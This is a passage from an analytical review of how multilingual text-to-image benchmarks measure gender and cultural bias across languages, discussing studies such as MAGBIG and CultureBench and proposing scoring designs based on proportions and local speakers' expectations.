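*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl et al., 2024) introduced MAGBIG, a benchmark that covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in prompts such as "a photo of an accountant" and "a photo of an ambitious person". Native speakers reviewed the translations from English into eight other languages. Five of these, including German, Spanish and Arabic, have different masculine and feminine nouns for most occupations, while Korean and Chinese have no grammatical gender. Five image generators each produced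 100 faces for each of 3,630 prompts, more than 1.8 million pictures in total, and software then classified each face as male or female.

The benchmark measures bias as the average distance from an even split. If a generator draws 90 men and 10 women for "accountant", that prompt contributes 0.4, the distance between 0.9 and 0.5. A prompt for another occupation that produces 10 men and 90 women also contributes 0.4. A score of 0 means an even split for every prompt, and 0.5 means that every prompt produced only one sex.

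Friedrich and colleagues found substantial bias in every language the generators supported. In one example, the generator MultiFusion started from the same noise and drew almost the same picture for English "doctor" and German "Doktor", but changed the doctor's sex. Across the benchmark, however, the amount of bias was not clearly related to how a language marks gender. For MultiFusion, switching from French to Spanish increased the bias considerably, although the two languages have similar gender systems.

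The researchers also tried to avoid gendered nouns by describing the job, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". This usually reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The longer prompts also tended to produce pictures of someone at work instead of portraits. When a prompt used an explicitly feminine noun, nearly all the pictures showed women. The generators could therefore follow a clear instruction about sex, and the bias appeared when the prompt left it open.

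When a generator had not learned a language, its bias scores in that language were close to what random choice would give. The sexes were balanced because the generator was producing images almost at random. The pictures matched the prompts badly, and a generator sometimes needed thousands of attempts to produce 100 visible faces. A researcher who saw only the score might wrongly conclude that the culture behind the language had more equal ideas about men and women.

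#### Words whose gender contradicts the stereotype

*Beyond Content* (Saeed, Raza and colleagues, 2025) used words chosen to make the effect of grammatical gender easier to see. French "une sentinelle" is feminine, but people usually think of a guard as a man. German "der Wildfang" is masculine, but the English translation in the test is "tomboy". The study used 40 such words in each of French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. Three generators produced 28,800 pictures from the original words and their English and Chinese translations, and three image models voted on the sex of each person shown.

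The table gives averages over the five languages, calculated from the results that Saeed and colleagues report for each language and generator.

| Generator | Men for masculine words: English | Men for masculine words: original | Women for feminine words: English | Women for feminine words: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 14% | 82% | 22% | 36% |
| Ideogram 3 | 14% | 68% | 32% | 42% |
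| DALL-E 3 | 40% | 71% | 49% | 35% |

Masculine words raised the share of men by an average of 51 percentage points over English, and the effect was large in every language and with every generator. Feminine words had a much weaker effect. The paper's abstract compares 38 percent women in the gendered languages with 28 percent in English, but the detailed results average to 35 percent for English, which makes the difference about three points. The difference was statistically significant in seven of 15 comparisons, and in some of those feminine words lowered the share of women. DALL-E 3 produced fewer women for feminine German and Russian words than for their English translations, possibly because its system translates every prompt into English first.

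This result is compatible with MAGBIG, which found no clear relation between grammar and bias. MAGBIG measures how far the images are from an even split between men and women, in either direction. A masculine noun could increase the bias for an occupation that generators already draw as male and reduce it for one they usually draw as female, so the average might hardly change. Saeed and colleagues chose words whose grammatical gender contradicts the stereotype, which is where grammar can have the largest visible effect.

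Some of the 51 points probably come from differences in meaning between words and their translations, though. "Tomboy" refers only to girls, while "Wildfang" can mean any boisterous child, so a picture of a boy is correct for the German word. Another of the study's examples is "gossip", which can mean a person in English, while German "der Tratsch" and French "un commérage" refer to the talk. Masculine words still had large effects in a check within categories such as occupations, but this check could not remove mismatches between a word and its translation.

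The prompts also marked gender in words other than the noun. The French for "a single ... engaged at work" was "une seule ... engagée" with a feminine noun and "un seul ... engagé" with a masculine one. These words might affect the images as much as the noun does. Which word is responsible matters little for a benchmark, because the cause is grammatical either way.

An effect of this size would matter to a cross-consistency score. Suppose a generator draws 78 percent women for an English word and 27 percent for its masculine translation, roughly the averages that Saeed and colleagues found. With the similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 used earlier, the translation would score 0.086 lower than a copy of the English mix (0.3 × 0.56 × 0.51). The loss in the worked example was about the same, 0.09, but came entirely from a difference in what two communities expected, so the score alone doesn't show whether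 a loss comes from a masculine translation or from different expectations.

Grammar probably has a smaller effect for "person". German "Person", French "personne" and Spanish "persona" are grammatically feminine, and feminine words did little to change the pictures.

### Pictures that stay neutral

Shi and colleagues worry that a generator might have the opposite fault and draw the same neutral or English-looking scene in every language. Their benchmark, CultureBench, contains 7,932 real pictures from 15 groups defined by language or region. Each picture has one caption with only a plain noun phrase, such as "box made of metal", and another with a cultural modifier, as in "people wearing Chinese clothes".

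They gave both kinds of caption, in the local language, to two multilingual generators. Two AI models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then assigned each picture to one of the 15 groups or labelled it unrecognisable. Random guessing among these 16 options would be right about 6 percent of the time.

| Prompt and treatment | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Noun only | 23.05% | 21.65% |
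| Noun with cultural modifier | 44.39% | 35.62% |
| With modifier, culture-sensitive neurons masked | 12.04% | 7.65% |
| With modifier, same number of random neurons masked | 42.45% | 33.04% |

No other generator scored above about 25 percent with plain nouns, and Stable Diffusion XL scored 9.36 percent. Shi and colleagues conclude that generators have learned what different cultures look like but that a noun alone does not activate what they have learned.

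To test this, Shi and colleagues compared what happened inside the text encoder with and without the modifiers. They found a small set of neurons, or internal units, that responded mainly when a modifier was present. When they masked these neurons, or switched them off, PEA-Diffusion's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. They also boosted the neurons for China or Italy while the generator worked from a neutral English prompt, and its pictures took on a Chinese or Italian style.

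This is good evidence that the generators contain cultural information and that a few units help control it. The researchers found those units by looking for a response to the modifiers, which often name the culture, so masking the units may only stop the generator from acting on the words "Chinese clothes". The evidence doesn't show that a plain noun should activate the units, or that a Chinese speaker who asks for a metal box wants one that looks Chinese.

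The judges may also reward stereotypes. A photograph of a Japanese office worker in a plain grey room could be exactly what a Japanese speaker expected, but a judge would probably not recognise it without a cue such as a kimono, and the generator would get no credit. Experts removed stereotyped pictures from CultureBench itself, but they could not control what the generators produced.

Shi and colleagues found that the judge models were about as accurate as 30 human experts, at 91.57 percent and 94.18 percent respectively. The task was to pick which of four real photographs matched a named cultural element, so the result provides little evidence about whether a generated picture of an ordinary thing should look local. In another study, 50 people rated generated pictures and preferred those from the researchers' improved generator, but the rating form told them which culture to look for.

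AltDiffusion performed best in Holtermann and colleagues' test because its pictures mostly followed the content of the request rather than its language. In Shi and colleagues' test, the pictures it made from plain nouns failed more than three quarters of the time, largely because they did not show the culture of the language. The two results are consistent, and whether they are good depends on whether one wants language neutrality or cultural adaptation.

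The language of the prompt strongly influenced FLUX.1's pictures in one test, but in the other the judges could identify the culture only 14.83 percent of the time. Both results can hold because a picture can depend heavily on the language without looking like anything from the culture. For example, a forest with no people in it would be typical of Finnish prompts, but it could also be in Canada.

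### Why a generator draws something different

*On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) introduced LingT2I, a larger benchmark with 33,000 prompts in ten widely used languages. The benchmark tests both the content of the pictures and the text inside them. The paper finds unequal performance across languages and language-dependent patterns in the pictures, which it attributes to linguistic factors and their cultural contexts. This explanation covers several causes, which have different consequences for Saxon and Wang's claim.

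Translating a prompt may change the picture because the word means something different, because the grammar specifies a sex that English leaves open, or because the generator responds to the script. The training data may also have few or unusual pictures captioned in that language, or the generator may not process the prompt correctly. Only a difference in meaning would support Saxon and Wang's explanation.

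The script of a prompt can by itself affect the image. Holtermann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lukas Struppek and colleagues replaced a single character in a prompt with a lookalike from another script. This sometimes added elements of a culture associated with that script. But script can't explain everything. The scores for Chinese prompts correlated at 0.7 with those for Korean, which has its own alphabet, and at only 0.3 with those for Japanese, which uses many Chinese characters.

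The effects of meaning and training data are especially hard to separate. A generator can learn differences between how Japanese speakers use "hito" and how English speakers use "person" only from its training data, which also contains accidental patterns. For example, a large share of the captions in a language might come from one shopping site or photo agency, and the generator would learn that source's pictures as if they showed what the word meant. Researchers cannot tell from the generated pictures alone whether a difference reflects how speakers use the word or where the captions came from.

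A forest drawn for a Finnish prompt is therefore not evidence that Finns expect one. The generator had not been trained to understand Finnish, it drew trees for requests about people from many countries, and no one asked Finnish speakers what they expected. Even a more plausible difference, such as older men for the Japanese prompt than for the English one, could have the same cause as the trees rather than a cultural one.

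### How to separate the causes

Researchers can test most of these causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change or check | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to understand | The noun, within one language | Pictures of spoons are as far off as pictures of people |
| Grammar | The gender of the noun or of the words around it | The share of men changes although the person described is the same |
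| Script | The alphabet, with the same words | The pictures change with the letters |
| Training pictures | The language of the captions, with the same pictures | The difference disappears when both languages have the same training pictures |
| Meaning | What speakers say they expect | Speakers of the two languages expect different pictures for the bare word |

#### Understanding

A test should leave out any language the generator can't follow. Friedrich and colleagues counted how many attempts a generator needed to produce 100 faces. Before their study of cultural values, Lyu and colleagues checked whether generators could follow the languages they planned to test. When they asked the open generator HiDream-O1 for a married couple spending their leisure time, it drew a couple from the English and Chinese prompts but not from the Thai and Hindi ones. They then tested Thai and Hindi only on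 three commercial systems that could handle them.

A generator can also understand a language imperfectly, as *WeGenBench* found for Chinese in recent generators. Researchers therefore need control nouns, common words for things that look much the same everywhere, such as spoons or bananas. Comparing "person" with these nouns applies psychologists' check for item bias to a single generator. If "person" scores 0.12 lower in Japanese than in English, and 20 control nouns score 0.10 lower on average, only the remaining 0.02 could be specific to "person". If the gap for individual control nouns varies between 0.05 and 0.15, that 0.02 is well within the normal variation.

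#### Grammar and script

Languages without grammatical gender, such as Finnish, Turkish and Chinese, avoid the most obvious effect of grammar. In other languages, researchers can compare two acceptable words with different genders, such as Spanish "persona" (feminine) and "ser humano" (human being, masculine), although these also differ slightly in meaning. A test should include several such pairs so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of word.

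Serbian is useful for testing whether script affects the images a generator produces, because its speakers read and write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A sentence has the same meaning and grammar in either script, so neither could explain why the Cyrillic version produced, for example, more Orthodox churches. Script might still not be the only cause, since Cyrillic and Latin captions in the training data may come from different websites and accompany different pictures.

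#### Training pictures

Researchers could rule out this cause most cleanly by training generators specifically for the test. They could take a large set of pictures with English captions, translate the captions into Japanese and train one generator on both versions. "Person" and its Japanese translation would then accompany the same pictures. For a second generator, they could replace the translated half with pictures originally captioned in Japanese. If only the second generator drew different people in the two languages, the difference would come from the training pictures or from what Japanese captioners chose to write about them. This would be expensive at the scale of a leading generator, but a small one might reveal a large effect.

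#### Language and country

Lyu and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt's language from that of naming a country. They used 960 social situations, either with no place given or set in a named country. A score from −1 to 1 showed which of two opposing values, such as hierarchy or equality, the pictures favoured. When they switched the prompts from English to Chinese without naming a country, no average score changed by more than 0.09. Changing the named country from the United States to China raised the hierarchy score by 0.31 in English prompts and 0.28 in Chinese ones.

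These systems understand Chinese fairly well, and the language alone made little difference to their output. This is consistent with the idea that many of the dramatic effects in older generators came from poor understanding, but it does not prove it. Lyu and colleagues measured values, not people's age, clothes or faces, and the faces could change while the values stayed the same.

#### Speakers' expectations

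These checks can rule causes out, but researchers would still need the missing survey about the bare words to compare speakers' answers with what the generator draws. For example, English speakers might expect a man for "person" 50 percent of the time and Japanese speakers 60 percent, while a generator draws men in 50 percent of its pictures from English prompts and 90 percent of those from Japanese prompts. Japanese speakers would expect a man more often, as the pictures suggest, but that 10-point difference would leave three quarters of the generator's 40-point gap unexplained.

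## Whether a different benchmark design can remove the ceiling

CoCo-CroLa has a ceiling because it uses English pictures as the standard for every language. Researchers could choose a different standard, but they would first have to decide whether a generator should draw the same thing in every language or something suited to each community.

### Two aims and one family meal

Manea and Libovický (2025), in *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, call these aims language neutrality and cultural awareness, and describe them as competing goals that researchers rarely mention. They reviewed 33 models and 23 benchmarks that combine images with text. About two thirds of the benchmarks rely on translation, which favours neutrality. The review left out image generators, but the same conflict arises there.

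Neutrality suits their example of a dog, which means the same thing in any language, better than it suits a family meal. They suggest that an American might think of a Thanksgiving dinner with turkey and pie, and someone in Japan of a meal with miso soup. The table shows how each kind of benchmark would judge three pictures made from the Japanese translation of "a photograph of a family meal" if the generator draws turkey dinners for the English prompt.

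| Picture from the Japanese prompt | Neutrality benchmark | Adaptation benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey and pie | Pass | Fail |
| Rice, grilled fish and miso soup | Fail | Pass |
| Curry rice on a plain table | Fail | Probably fail |

Many Japanese families eat curry rice at home, so the third picture could be exactly what a Japanese speaker expected. It doesn't look like a turkey dinner, but nothing marks it as Japanese either. It would probably fail on CultureBench because the judges have to name the culture, even though Shi and colleagues wanted cultural details to roughly match real-world statistics.

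Similar names can hide the conflict between scores. Derakhshani and colleagues measure "cross-lingual consistency", and Shi and colleagues want "cross-lingual cultural consistency", but adding Japanese details to a picture would usually lower the first and raise the second. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 AI benchmarks for convergent validity (whether measures of the same thing agree) and discriminant validity (whether measures of different things diverge). If treated as measures of the same thing, the two consistency scores would probably lack convergent validity. Unclear aims are common in AI testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that more than half of the 445 benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all.

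### Fewer words or more translations

The simplest fix is to delete "face", "person" and "man" from the benchmark. A milder one is to keep such items but label them. *Global MMLU* (2024), a set of exam questions in many languages, labels the questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture and ranks 14 language models with and without them, so readers can see whether they change the ranking.

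Deleting three of CoCo-CroLa's 193 nouns would hardly change the average. Deleting all 48 nouns for people, body parts and facial expressions would remove the whole 2.2-point distortion estimated earlier, but the benchmark would no longer measure how well a generator draws people. The problem would also persist among the remaining 145 nouns, since raters in different regions disagreed about storefronts and cooking pots. Researchers also can't use the scores alone to decide which words to delete, because a low score may just mean that the generator hasn't learned the word.

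Accepting several translations fixes a different fault, the score's dependence on one translator's choice. A Spanish entry could include both "maestro" and "maestra", and a Japanese entry both "josei" and "onna". But the researchers would need a rule for combining the results. If they kept the best score for each concept, they would be choosing whichever word produced the most English-looking pictures.

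Extra translations also don't help when every correct word brings to mind a different picture from the English word. In the worked example, local speakers expected the first kind of picture 30 percent of the time, and a generator that matched this expectation scored 0.614. If a second translation led them to expect it 40 percent of the time, a generator that matched the new expectation would score 0.632 on that word. A generator that copied the English mix would still score 0.704.

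### Concepts and pictures chosen by native speakers

Benchmark designers can also start from each language instead of translating from English. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) does this with MaRVL, a benchmark in Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese. Models must classify a caption as true or false of a pair of photographs.

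Liu and colleagues began with 18 broad topics, such as clothing, fruit and sport, from a dictionary project covering languages around the world. For each topic, five native speakers of each language listed 5 to 10 concepts that were common or representative among its speakers. The researchers kept roughly the five most popular concepts per topic, as long as at least two people had named them, which gave 86 to 96 concepts per language. About a fifth of the final concepts, such as Turkish oil wrestling, were missing from WordNet, the English database behind many image collections.

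Two native speakers per language then looked for 12 photographs of each concept, again choosing common or representative ones. For the captions, a writer received eight photographs of a concept in four random pairs and wrote a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. Other speakers checked the answers. In a final test, people agreed with the caption writers 96 percent of the time.

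Two multilingual models scored about 73 percent on a similar English test but only 54 and 56 percent on MaRVL, where guessing gives 50. To find out why, Liu and colleagues had the Chinese captions translated into English by hand. The models still scored about 10 points lower than on the English test, so the unfamiliar concepts and pictures were part of the difficulty. When the researchers instead translated part of the English test into Chinese, the multilingual models lost 16 points, so language also made the task harder.

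An image benchmark built this way would no longer depend on English pictures. This matters even for a shared concept, since MaRVL's photographs of basketball from the five languages differ in who is playing and where. But none of its 18 topics covers people or parts of the body, so MaRVL provides no reference pictures for "person", "man" or "face". Many of the people hired through one of its two recruitment websites lived in North America or Western Europe, which may have affected what they considered typical. Only two people chose pictures for each language, which is too few to show how common each kind of picture is.

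The design also makes languages harder to compare. Most models did better on the Turkish captions than on the Chinese ones when both were translated into English, but the two sets contain different concepts and photographs, so the gap might only reflect harder Chinese items.

### Reference pictures from the same community

Researchers could keep CoCo-CroLa's word list but compare Japanese pictures with a set that Japanese speakers had chosen for the same word. This would stop a generator from gaining points by copying the English mix, but average similarity would still not be a good score. The table extends the worked example, using the same proportions and similarities.

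| Pictures in the test language (first kind / second kind) | Similarity to English set | Similarity to local set | Error in local proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet local expectations (30 / 70) | 0.614 | 0.674 | 0 |
| Copy the English mix (80 / 20) | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.50 |
| Only the first kind (100 / 0) | 0.740 | 0.590 | 0.98 |
| Only the second kind (0 / 100) | 0.560 | 0.710 | 0.18 |

With a local reference set, the generator that meets local expectations scores higher than the copy but lower than one that draws only the local majority's picture. Average similarity rewards a lack of variety whichever community supplies the reference pictures, so changing them would replace an English stereotype with a local one.

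The best honest score also varies between communities. A generator that exactly matched expectations would score 0.704 in English and 0.674 in the second language, because that community expects a more even mix. A user who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the generator did worse in the second language.

### Scoring the proportions

The last column of the table avoids this by comparing proportions directly. It uses a formula from Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*:

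error = Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of a generator's pictures that belong to group *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the target share. Copying the English mix gives an error of (0.8 − 0.3)² + (0.2 − 0.7)², or 0.50. A generator that meets local expectations has an error of zero, and it could do the same in every other language. This removes the ceiling, because one community's expectations don't count against the generator in another community's language.

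Nizam and Davis built a system that steers the skin tones in generated pictures towards a target. Users can choose equal shares, a country's statistics, or their own mix. For prompts without reliable statistics, such as "a smiling person", the default is an equal share of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Nizam and Davis state the target openly and measure how closely the pictures follow it, but they don't try to establish which target is right. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) takes a similar approach to text, comparing the spread of language models' answers with the spread of people's answers in the World Values Survey.

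Proportion scoring needs more pictures than CoCo-CroLa's ten. With ten pictures, a generator whose true mix was exactly 30/70 would have an average error of 0.042 from chance alone, about the same as the error from a true mix of 45/55. With 400 pictures per prompt, as in Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, the error from chance would fall to about 0.001.

Someone also has to decide which groups to count. Skin tone is easy for software to measure, but it may not be how people in a given community tell social groups apart. Clothes or age could matter more to them. A generator could match every proportion the benchmark measures and still badly misrepresent groups it doesn't count.

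Matching the proportions doesn't necessarily satisfy the most people. Suppose 70 percent of local speakers want only the second kind of picture and the other 30 percent want only the first. If each person sees one picture, a generator that draws the two kinds in those proportions will satisfy 58 percent of them, while one that always draws the second kind will satisfy 70 percent. Matching the proportions is better when speakers expect a varied set, or when it matters that a minority's picture appears at all.

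Any of these scores should come with results for each concept. This doesn't change what counts as a good picture, but it prevents opposite errors from cancelling out. For example, GPT Image 1.5 drew almost only men for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone", and its overall share of men hid this difference.

### Attributing pictures to cultures

*CAIRE* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2025) avoids reference sets of this kind. Its co-authors include Saxon, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, and they write that such multilingual work had lacked a tool for linking pictures to cultures. Their tool, also called CAIRE, first matches a picture to an entry in BabelNet, which covers about six million entities. A language model then reads the matching Wikipedia article, in some versions together with the picture, and rates the picture's relevance to each culture from 1 to 5. Users name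 the cultures, which can be cities or religions as well as countries.

CAIRE had an F1 score of 68.9 on pictures of rare things with strong cultural ties, such as Portuguese azulejo tiles, while the best model that received only the picture scored 41.0. F1 combines how many of the assigned labels are right with how many of the right labels are found.

CAIRE's advantage was much smaller for more ordinary subjects. People from ten countries rated how relevant pictures of 20 widespread concepts, including breakfast and weddings, were to their own country. CAIRE's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.66 for real photographs and 0.56 for generated pictures, compared with 0.61 and 0.52 for the same model without the retrieved information. CAIRE's correlation for generated pictures ranged from 0.46 in Mexico to 0.68 in India.

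"Person" would probably be harder still. If CAIRE matched a picture of an office worker to the Wikipedia article for "person" or "office", the article would contain little evidence of whether the picture suited Japan. The article for "kimono" would contain much more. Yayavaram and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could reinforce stereotypes. CAIRE measures how strongly a picture is associated with a culture, and people may not expect every picture to have a strong association.

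### Testing whether words work alike across languages

The test psychologists use for item bias could show which words behave differently in translation before anyone compares languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) applied such a test to two translated benchmarks for language models, MGSM (arithmetic problems) and Global MMLU. About 100 models answered each benchmark.

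In the simplest version of the statistical model they used, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty *b*:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

When the two are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Some languages are harder for the models overall, so Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty rankings to put each language on the same scale as English. They then checked which of the other questions had become unusually easy or hard.

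Dhar and colleagues found that, on average, 48.3 percent of the MGSM questions and 31.8 percent of the Global MMLU questions they tested had shifted significantly in difficulty. The typical MGSM shift was 1.14 units, enough to change a 50 percent chance of success to 24 or 76 percent. They suggest retranslating or removing the affected questions.

Nearly half of the arithmetic problems shifted even though they contain few culturally contested concepts, so a word could fail the same test without being contested. The test also requires many systems, and Saxon and Wang had nine. And it can miss a bias that affects all the words, including the stable ones that set the common scale.

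Some researchers question whether items need to work alike in every group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a dispute over a well-known index of values about personal freedom. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict versions of the requirement, while Boris Sokolov found that most of the index doesn't meet it. In an image benchmark, the requirement would suit a test of language neutrality, but in a test of cultural adaptation it could remove the words for which communities expect different pictures.

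### Thick evaluation

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, doubt that a single score can capture how well a picture represents a culture. They take the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thick description of a wink includes what the wink meant as well as the fact that an eye closed. They asked 37 people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India to write prompts about their own cultures, judge the resulting pictures individually and then discuss them in four-hour workshops.

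The participants judged the pictures by five kinds of criteria. Some objects were incorrect, such as a badly drawn Lotus Tower, a landmark in Sri Lanka. Expected things could be missing, such as beaches in pictures of Sri Lanka. A sari could belong to the wrong region of India. A picture could be incoherent, as when Chinese-looking lanterns appeared in a Sri Lankan New Year scene. A plausible picture could also have unwelcome connotations. Pakistani participants objected that a set in which every man had a beard repeated a Western stereotype.

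A reference photograph can be used to check whether an image of the Lotus Tower is correct, but not whether a set of images shows too many beards. Participants in Pakistan also disagreed about pictures of women in traditional clothes. One thought the pictures should show the culture and not a small minority of women. Another replied that one of the four pictures could show a woman from "a modern society". They disagreed partly about proportions, and an average rating would not have shown their reasons.

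Thick evaluation can't replace a benchmark, because 37 people are too few to establish what share of a country expects each kind of picture. Qadri and colleagues accept that the method is hard to scale and don't claim that their findings apply elsewhere. But researchers could use workshops to learn which features to count in a larger survey. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), evaluators write down what a picture should and should not include before they generate it. This is a useful precaution, because people who have already seen a picture may accept something they would not have expected.

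### Whose expectations count for Spanish

A local reference set requires a definition of "local". In *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on culture and language technology, 72.8 percent of the papers surveyed used language as their main stand-in for culture, and 22.2 percent used countries or regions. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) illustrates the weakness of relying on language through the example of a medical question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

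These differences also appear in AI models. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) found that language models did better on questions about Spain than on questions about Latin America. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared seven Spanish-speaking countries. Switching off the units linked to Mexico lowered accuracy on questions about Mexico by 6.8 points, and the same test for Uruguay lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Switching off one country's units often disrupted answers about the other countries too, so the model seems to combine shared and national information.

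Suppose that 70 percent of people in Mexico and 40 percent in Spain expect a certain kind of picture. If a benchmark gave Mexico three times the weight of Spain because of its larger population, the target would be 62.5 percent. A generator that matched this target exactly would have an error of 0.01 by Mexican expectations and 0.10 by Spanish ones. Equal weights would give an error of 0.045 in both countries, but the language the countries share doesn't determine which weighting to use.

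Researchers could avoid pooling by scoring the pictures separately against each country's expectations. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) does something similar for text by testing whether language models' answers in Portuguese are closer to the values of people in Portugal or Brazil. Naming a place in the prompt, as Urman and colleagues did, would specify which country the user means, but the benchmark would no longer test the word on its own.

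### Following local expectations for "person"

Proportion scoring can also reward a generator for reproducing inequality. Suppose Turkish speakers expect a man for "person" 90 percent of the time, as in the Google results. A generator that drew nine men for every woman would have an error of zero, while one that drew equal numbers would have an error of 0.32.

One argument for accepting this is that Turkish speakers determine how to use Turkish words, and a foreign company has no obvious authority to correct them. The company's own default may be no more neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, produced almost entirely female pictures of "a person". Well-meant attempts to add diversity can also fail. A Kashmiri participant in Qadri and colleagues' study said that adding women in hijabs might increase diversity elsewhere, but in Kashmir it showed only the majority.

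However, a Turkish speaker who pictures a man for "person" still considers women persons. The expectation may come from unequal news coverage or employment, and an image generator that repeats it could strengthen it. Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiments support this concern, since biased search results changed both whom participants pictured in an unfamiliar job and whom they chose to hire. People can also expect a picture of a man without wanting one, and about half of Turkish speakers are women. For the related case of jobs, Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) describes the aim of producing pictures that reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse".

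For the sex of "a person", the second side has the better case, because the local population provides a standard that doesn't depend on English speakers or local habits. Japanese speakers who expect Japanese faces would be roughly right about the people on a Japanese street, but a Turkish speaker who expects nine people in ten to be men would be wrong about Turkey, where women are half the population. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared eight generators with the population of the whole world. Three of them produced white faces more than 80 percent of the time, although the world figure is about 11 percent. The world's population is a sensible standard for a generator's overall output, but an odd one for the images it produces from a Finnish prompt.

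Population figures are an incomplete standard for judging generated images. Even if a generator matched the statistics perfectly, a group that makes up 2 percent of a country would be missing from a set of ten pictures about 82 percent of the time. A census also can't determine what a person should wear or how much of the frame the face should fill, so local expectations are a more reasonable guide for those features. A benchmark could report separately how far the images are from what speakers expect, what they want and the makeup of the country's population.

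### Where the ceiling is unavoidable

Saxon and Wang wrote that the upper bound is unavoidable for "inherently cross-cultural benchmarks". This is true of benchmarks that apply one standard to every language and treat the score as a sign of how well a generator serves each community. If two communities expect different proportions, a single target can match at most one of them, so a generator that meets both communities' expectations must miss the target in at least one language.

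The argument fails if either condition is missing. If the aim is only language neutrality, a generator can get the top score by drawing the same mix everywhere, and the score is a valid measure of sameness whatever local speakers expected. If each community has its own target and the benchmark scores proportions, a generator can get the top score in every language by matching each community's target.

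A third kind of benchmark has no top score. Lyu and colleagues describe which values pictures express without calling any of them correct. Their prompts don't specify values, and their translators avoided adapting scenes to the local culture because doing so could have introduced a value into the prompt. In a check of 60 pictures, their automatic judgements matched those of human reviewers 84.2 percent of the time. Researchers could describe pictures of "a person" in the same way, but users could not rely on the results to choose a generator.

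Separate targets make scores harder to compare across languages. Manea and Libovický write that "having culture-aware but still identical tests is not possible", and proportion scoring has the same problem. Only an error of zero means the same thing in every language. A generator that draws only one kind of picture has an error of 0.50 if speakers expect an even split, and up to 0.98 if they expect a 30/70 split.

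Researchers could make the scores easier to interpret by surveying two random groups of speakers in each language and measuring how far apart their answers are. If a generator's pictures matched the first group's answers as closely as the second group's answers did, the generator would have done about as well as another sample of speakers could. The comparison would work best with groups of the same size in every language, since small groups differ more by chance. Researchers would also need the missing survey about the bare words.
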